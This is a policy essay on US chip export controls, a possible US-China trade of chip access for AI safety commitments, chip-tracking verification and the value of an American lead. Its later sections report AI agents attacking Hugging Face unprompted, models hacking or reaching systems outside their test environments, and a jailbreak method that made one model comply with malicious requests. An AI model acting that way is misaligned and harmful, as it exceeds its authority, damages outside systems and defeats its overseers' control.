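The rapport between Trump and Xi is unlikely to produce an agreement that requires major concessions from either country. Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China in May 2026 that if Washington had to offer the "sweetener" of loosening or removing the chip controls to get a safety agreement with Beijing, it would be "a trade worth considering". Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review AI models before release, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would let companies publish the weights of powerful models. He expects other countries would have to go along, because none has its own complete supply of AI technology.

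Mallaby supported the controls in early 2023. He began to doubt them after an eight-day book tour of China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and people brought up safety unprompted. His Chinese translator warned him not to read too much into this, saying the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster. Mallaby isn't sure a deal is possible, and he wouldn't lift the controls without getting something in return.

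The best argument for the trade is that Washington would give up a delay of some months in China's AI progress to prevent the open release of highly capable models, which it could never undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back from criminals who have downloaded them. Mallaby thinks China will probably restrict models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos at home, to protect its own networks. But self-interest might not stop Beijing from letting companies export open-weight versions, because disruption in the West could suit it.

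Washington has also traded chip access for less than safety commitments. It included the H20 in a deal over magnets, and it approved H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) warned that the H200 deal would strengthen China's military and endanger the future of the controls.

### Should Washington pay for safety at all?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He doesn't spell out his reasons, but his case for talks suggests one: both countries now take extreme risks seriously, so neither should need an incentive to manage them. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called the results similar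 to his company's. Singer proposes that the two governments start by comparing how they test models.

Brookings published similar advice two months later. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of safety talks and not treating the talks as a negotiation. Each side would describe its own methods and adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. The proposal is modeled on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which each government could accept for its own reasons. The paper also advises Washington against using safety talks to press China on open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as another way to hold back its companies. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become a tool of containment, according to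 a column in Jewish World Review.

Chris McGuire also thinks the two countries could borrow parts of the nuclear non-proliferation system while competing fiercely. In his CFR debate with Mallaby, he said the United States wouldn't have to supply its main adversary with its best technology to do this, because China also has an interest in keeping AI away from terrorists.

These objections are convincing for commitments that require little sacrifice from China. But Chinese companies reach most of their foreign users through open-weight models, and comparing test methods won't persuade Beijing to restrict their release. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this, and expect the talks to reach release restrictions only after a long period of building confidence. Anyone who thinks that dangerous open-weight models are a year or two away therefore has a reason to offer Beijing something in return for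 restrictions, such as chip access.

Another objection, from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard expert on treaties, is that it is hard to define what an AI treaty forbids. He told Mallaby that a nuclear weapon looks different from a power plant, whereas the same AI can serve good and bad ends. A ban on publishing weights avoids some of this difficulty, though the two sides would still have to agree on which models are too powerful to publish.

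Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, citing smuggling, more efficient models and the benefits of applying AI widely. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on what queries people can run on advanced models and checks on who rents computing power. The article doesn't discuss a safety deal, but if export controls are becoming less effective, the US has a reason to trade them soon. However, Beijing can also see them weakening and will offer less to have them eased.

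Washington would also have to decide what it wants from a trade. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that neither Biden nor Trump ever said what would make the American lead secure enough to relax the controls. Without knowing this, Beijing can't tell which concession would be enough.

### Who could take back what

Once a country has delivered its side of a bargain, it has to hope that the other keeps delivering. Washington could stop or reverse some of its possible concessions much more easily than others.

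| Washington's offer | If China breaks its promise | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Washington can cut it off at once | High for AI companies, but insecure |
| AI chips | Future sales stop, but delivered chips keep working | High for AI companies, but bad for Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Future sales stop, but delivered memory stays | High, because Huawei is short of it |
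| Chipmaking tools | Machines stay, though they need foreign parts and service | Highest in the long run |

Rented computing power is the safest thing for Washington to offer. McGuire notes that the United States could cut off a Chinese company's access to American data centers at any time, whereas stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect. The November 2026 rule makes this kind of deal easier to arrange for data centers abroad, because BIS could make safety tests a condition of each license. But Beijing has the most reason to distrust this offer, because it would also know that Washington could cut off access at any time.

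Delivering chips in batches would reduce, but not remove, the risk that China breaks its safety commitments. Suppose Washington promises ten equal batches and will stop if China breaks its commitments, and that breaking them is worth as much to Beijing as three batches. Beijing has good reason to comply while more than three batches are still to come, but not once three or fewer remain. An agreement with no final batch would avoid this problem for as long as Beijing wanted American chips.

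China's commitments also differ in how easily Americans could detect a breach. The promise Mallaby wants most, not to publish the weights of powerful models, is the easiest to check because anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes them. Stopping chip sales in response would come too late, though, because the model would already be public. A promise to test models before release would be harder to check, since a developer could run weak tests and report good results. A limit on the size of training runs would be harder still, because someone would have to measure what the chips are doing.

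### What the hardware could prove

The most mature kind of check shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds can't have come from more than 100t kilometers away. Suppose BIS has licensed chips for a data center in southern Malaysia and uses a server in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the signal but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem closer than it is.

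Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and software that tracks inventory. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

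Location checks would be much less useful for a safety deal than for catching smugglers, because chips sold under such a deal would be in China legally. A timed signal could confirm that a chip was still near Beijing, but it could not show whether the chip was in Alibaba's data center or a military laboratory across town, or what it was computing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that might fill such gaps. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

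| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer uses, and for how long | Usable now | Leave out chips that companies own |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a cluster is training AI | Usable now if the provider cooperates | Untested against deliberate evasion |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from climate simulation |
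| Counting operations on the chip | How large a training run is | Needs research | No working prototype |

Counting operations on the chip might require little extra circuitry. In one design, 10,000 tiny security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Each would track an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. The H100 already has counters for operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

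The bigger obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If they started now, it would come into wide use between about 2032 and 2034, after the period that Amodei considers critical.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them, and it calls these measures technically sufficient today. Inspectors could perhaps make up for the missing hardware, but each country would have to let the other's into its largest data centers. *Contain and Verify*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, calls methods for confirming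 that a rival isn't building powerful AI "very understudied".

### The Chip Security Act and China's suspicions

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, up from 180 days in the version introduced in May 2025. Commerce could choose timed signals, inspections or other methods. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

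The bill is one of three chip measures that lawmakers have been trying to pass with the annual defense bill (Senator Banks's office, *Tech*, 2026). The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

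Beijing already suspects that American chips can be used to monitor their owners. When China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). The devices were in the shipments, not the chips, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

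Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it wouldn't give Washington an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read to require a kill switch or any mechanism that limits where a chip works. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, which would be checked before the chip could connect. A Chinese company that bought chips with location checks could reasonably worry that Washington would later demand more control over them.

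American proposals to reward safeguards built into AI chips often exclude China. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes easing exports of these chips to allied and neutral countries but not to China, which might find ways around the safeguards.

### Why access may buy less each year

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, uses the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic leverage. The country using it must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant. The essay argues that recent American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. AI chips come closer to meeting them than most goods do, because Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere and Huawei can't yet match them. A demand that China stay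 permanently behind in AI would be far too large, but a demand that it keep a few dangerous models private might be small enough.

Any fixed offer of chips loses value as China's stock grows. A million H200s would add about 22 percent to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected Chinese companies to have by the end of 2026, but only 11 percent to the 8.8 million it expected a year later. The November rule may slow that growth. McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's now and will be 17 times better in two years. An offer of Nvidia's newest chips could therefore gain value for a while, but Congress may soon prohibit it.

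Beijing's behavior is the strongest evidence that access has lost value as a bargaining tool. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks who say Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. By the May 2026 summit, Beijing reportedly felt less urgency about getting relief from them. AI Central reports that Chinese customs agents had received orders in January to block the H200, and that Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, although Washington's terms required the chips to stay in China.

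Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares this refusal with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while its own network, UnionPay, caught up, even though shoppers and merchants got worse service. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment only in 2024. Beijing may be just as willing to accept weaker AI models for a few years in return for a strong chip industry. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise found that the H200 offer didn't seem to change China's push for domestic chips.

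A chips-for-safety deal would mostly reward Chinese AI companies, while the government that has to keep the safety promise would see the deal as a threat to Huawei. Beijing would probably value memory or chipmaking tools more, but these would help China make chips that Americans can't monitor. Chinese-made chips already supplied about a third of China's computing power in spring 2026. American law can't require location checks or operation counters in Huawei's Ascend chips, so Washington would need Beijing's consent to check them. It is unlikely to get that consent by offering H200s, which Beijing has already turned down.

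## What does the record mean for the safety case for restricting compute?

Beijing has shown little interest in trading safety commitments for chips, so whatever safety the controls provide has to come from denial itself. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains an early version of the argument. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote, because rivals in a tight race would feel forced to abandon caution. The full argument has five premises:

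1. Denying China chips gives the United States a lead.
2. The lead lasts through the period in which AI becomes dangerous.
3. Americans use the lead to be careful.
4. China's reaction doesn't cancel the gain.
5. The two countries can still reach an agreement on safety.

Supporters of restricting compute could do without an agreement with China if the US lead were long enough for American developers to make powerful AI safe on their own, but a shorter lead makes an agreement more necessary.

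### How long is the lead, and how long would it have to be?

The controls account for part of a large American advantage in compute, but rented chips, smuggling and distillation have kept the best Chinese models only about three to seven months behind. This evidence supports a more modest claim than the one Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made to a Senate committee in December 2025, that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

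Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead lasts, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A percentage gap is hard to convert into time, though, and the lag in months hasn't clearly narrowed since DeepSeek's R1. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also considers it unlikely that either side will gain a lead big enough for hegemony. The safety case requires a lead at least as long as the delay that safety work would cause, but it doesn't require hegemony.

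Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI act as its developers intend. A delay of that length would be longer than the whole American lead.

Slowing down gradually doesn't get around this. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction r of what it was, while the follower keeps its pace. The follower catches up after

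L / (1 − r) months,

and by then the leader has delayed its own progress by exactly L months. With a six-month lead and two-thirds speed, for example, the leader stays ahead for 18 months but gains only six months of extra time. In practice Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American models. Even so, Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is no longer than the delay Amodei wants, so the United States might have to spend all of it.

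### What has the United States done with its lead?

The best example of using a lead to be cautious is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. In June the company gave access to another 150 organizations (Fortune, 2026). Defenders used the time to fix bugs. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese company had published an equally capable open-weight model that spring, attackers could have used it to search for the same bugs.

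A lead of a few months can help against a specific danger, provided the developer withholds the model and defenders have something to fix. But an equally capable model from OpenAI or Google would also have shortened the time defenders had, and the chip controls do nothing to keep Anthropic ahead of those companies.

Mythos got the government's attention as well. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in early May the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. In June Trump issued an order on frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised it. That month Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough".

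In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither reason was about having a comfortable lead over China.

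Amodei also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. If he is right, any delay the controls caused in their first years did little for alignment, and a lead is much more useful now.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation based on this plan, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Supporters of the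 controls hoped a lead would make this kind of law possible, but so far it is a proposal.

In the November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said the United States should maintain export controls. In December he said he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone (Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). In 2025 he had suggested that a two-year lead could allow six months of safety work. His position in 2026 suggests he doesn't think the actual lead is long enough for the United States to stop by itself.

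### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent American safety measure of 2026 is a voluntary agreement. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up for frontier models:

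1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that the model doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
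4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

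None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or sets a minimum testing period. A company could set up all four and release models as quickly as before. If an auditor finds a serious flaw, the decision about what to do falls to the board, which answers to shareholders who want the product. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but the accord gives nobody the power to block a release.

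The accord could still help, because outside auditors and board committees make it harder for executives to suppress a warning, and Congress could later make the same structure compulsory. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments. The timing therefore fits a response to accidents better than a decision to use a lead over China to make time for safety.

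### American companies are racing each other

On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During the presentation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman showed some restraint that day, saying OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

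Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames competition over market share and investors' money, and notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. Their reaction makes sense if each company would prefer a slower race but feels unable to slow down alone, because it would lose customers to the others however far behind China is.

AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to release models later could look like one. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to discuss the pace of releases could also find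 ways to protect their profits from newcomers. Companies would not need an exemption to follow a law that set the same limits for everyone.

### China as an argument against rules

The objection that regulation would let China win remains strong, even though a US lead was supposed to weaken it. Besides the fights over California's SB 1047 and Biden's AI order, Abiri describes a 2025 bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Its supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the bill, but it didn't become law.

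Companies have used the argument to support a wide range of requests. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI a year later. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) was published within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown.

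Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tries to quantify the objection. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two most discussed safety bills when the essay came out, mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results. The essay estimates that this adds about 1 percent to the cost of training, and that outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent. If the United States could train a model ten times bigger than China's best without these rules, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger with them. Compute and efficiency together grow about elevenfold a year, as estimated earlier from public figures, so a 2 percent cost amounts to a delay of about three days.

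Selling chips to China would shrink the US lead far more than safety rules would. According to IFP projections cited in the essay, the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, depending on how much China smuggled, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed generous exports. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also wanted looser chip controls. If the size of the lead were their main concern, they would oppose chip exports more strongly than safety rules. So a longer lead probably wouldn't change their minds about regulation.

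However, the calculation covers only cheap rules. Holding back a finished model for a month loses a month, whatever the testing costs, and the speed limits Amodei now proposes would slow progress on purpose. For rules like those, worries about China are reasonable, and the length of the lead matters. According to the essay, the conflict will be stronger if strict American rules arrive around the time that China solves its chip shortage.

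On this evidence, the claim that Americans use their lead for caution is the weakest part of the safety case. Anthropic held back one dangerous model, and several companies accepted more oversight. But the government has not used the lead to set binding limits, and people in industry who support keeping the lead mostly ask for caution because the technology frightens them. This caution might have been even harder to achieve if China had caught up, but nobody has shown that the lead caused it.

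### What if superintelligence is near, or far off?

The value of a short lead depends heavily on when the most powerful AI arrives. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when BIS wrote the controls, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government, examined this in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 (reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays limited and uneven for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

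| AI progress | Copying | China | Advice on chip controls | Room for American caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten as far as enforceable | A deal for mutual restraint, but a fragile one |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute | The US could slow down alone |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useful to buy time, useless if China has its own chips | A deal is hard to enforce but more attractive |
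| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None specific | Holding back is attractive but risky |
| Limited | Hard | Racing | Still valuable | Focus on misuse |
| Limited | Hard | Not racing | None specific | Plenty |
| Limited | Easy | Racing | Less useful, might backfire | Little, since the US has to keep pace |
| Limited | Easy | Not racing | None specific | Not discussed |

Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls most when China is racing toward superintelligence, but they think the United States could most comfortably slow down alone when China isn't racing. The controls might therefore be most valuable for staying ahead when Americans feel least able to be careful. Sullivan and Feldman add that export controls can make catching up harder, so Washington can partly choose which situation it faces. They also expect that China would start racing overnight if the United States reached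 superintelligence.

The evidence from 2026 best fits a world where superintelligence is reachable, copying is quick and the Chinese government isn't racing to build it. Sullivan and Feldman call that a fleeting window for the United States. Using the window for safety would make sense, but they warn that China could be racing in secret.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) replied in February that AI progress had stalled. If so, strict controls would make American suppliers lose the world's biggest chip market and help Chinese chips replace theirs, with no decisive breakthrough to justify these harms. The claim that progress had stalled was wrong. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, has since reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Brookings also accepted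 that a blockade "might have made sense" if superintelligence were close and needed chips that only the United States had. Its reasoning now gives some support to the controls it criticized, but this support is limited because, as Brookings points out, the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely with domestic chips.

A little arithmetic shows why people with different timelines disagree so strongly. Suppose the controls bring a benefit B if the critical AI arrives while the lead holds, and a lasting cost C, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry and less cooperation, if it arrives later. With p as the chance that it arrives in time, the controls are worthwhile when

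pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit is three times the harm, p has to be above 25 percent, and if they are equal, above 50 percent. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of frontier labs believe that AI will keep improving predictably with more compute, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. On that timeline, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s matters little. It does matter if superintelligence is 20 years away, because by then the lead will probably be gone and the Chinese factories will still be there.

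But a short timeline alone isn't enough to make the safety case. B is large only if Americans use the lead to be more cautious, and it could be negative if they hurry because time is running out. A short timeline also leaves less time to pass laws, and the chip features that could verify a limit on training runs probably won't be in wide use before the early 2030s.

### Would restraint be harder against an equal rival?

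*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes a racing country as having two priorities, which are to avoid anything that slows its own AI and to slow its competitors. Under the safety case for chip controls, a country would slow its competitor but not race at home. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether a government can do the first without the second.

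Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the race as advocates of racing see it. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters, and it means that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They object that this leaves out the dangers of racing itself, such as losing control of AI or a preventive war by a country that fears losing. Suppose, for illustration, that any race, even by one country, lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. A lone racer now gets 2, the country that held back gets −2, and two racers get 0 each. The best choice then depends on q, the chance that the rival races. Holding back is worth 3 − 5q on average and racing is worth 2 − 2q, so a country should hold back when q is below one third.

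Supporters of the controls can reply that equal compute would make restraint harder still, because China could then do more damage if it raced while the United States held back. If the controls reduce that damage by a point, from −2 to −1, holding back is the better choice for the United States as long as q is below one half. But the controls also make a race easier to win. If that raises the American payoff from a two-sided race from 0 to 1, the limit falls back to one third. Which of these effects is stronger depends on what the leading country wants.

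If the controls convince Beijing that Washington is racing, Beijing has more reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize that countries can influence whether their rivals expect them to race. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. So far China has responded mainly by trying harder to make its own chips. That effort hasn't eliminated the American lead, though it could if China's resentment of the controls lasts long enough. The two governments have kept talking about safety, but they haven't agreed to anything that would slow either of them down.

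Abiri's argument is about deregulation, not chips. He disputes the idea that a country should give up safety rules to gain speed, which makes sense only if leads last, the rules slow development significantly and extra speed improves security. Supporters of the controls can agree with him, since they propose to gain time by slowing China instead. His doubt that leads last is a bigger problem for them. But if capabilities spread within months, American companies also gain little by skipping safety tests to get slightly further ahead.

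### Accidents, misuse and an enforceable pause

The controls serve some safety goals better than others. They can help prevent accidents, in which developers lose control of their own AI, by keeping the largest training runs away from careless companies. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Yet the incidents that prompted the White House accord involved models from American companies with plenty of chips. Those companies are further ahead and may disclose more, so the comparison doesn't prove that Chinese companies are safer. It does show that the controls can't substitute for caution at American companies.

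Delay is useful in itself against misuse, as the Firefox repairs show. Chinese open-weight models are a particular worry because anyone can remove their safeguards, and some have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites US government tests in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chip controls can delay a dangerous open-weight model, probably by months, since better methods keep reducing the compute needed to build one. The controls might also make open-weight releases more likely, since a chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their models.

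The controls' effect on a pause is harder to judge. A compute gap would give the United States more time to notice and respond if China cheated. Astral Codex Ten adds that tags showing where chips are and how their owners use them would help stop smuggling and monitor a pause. But Washington can't require these tags on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the controls may reduce China's compute while increasing the share of it that can't be checked without Beijing's help.
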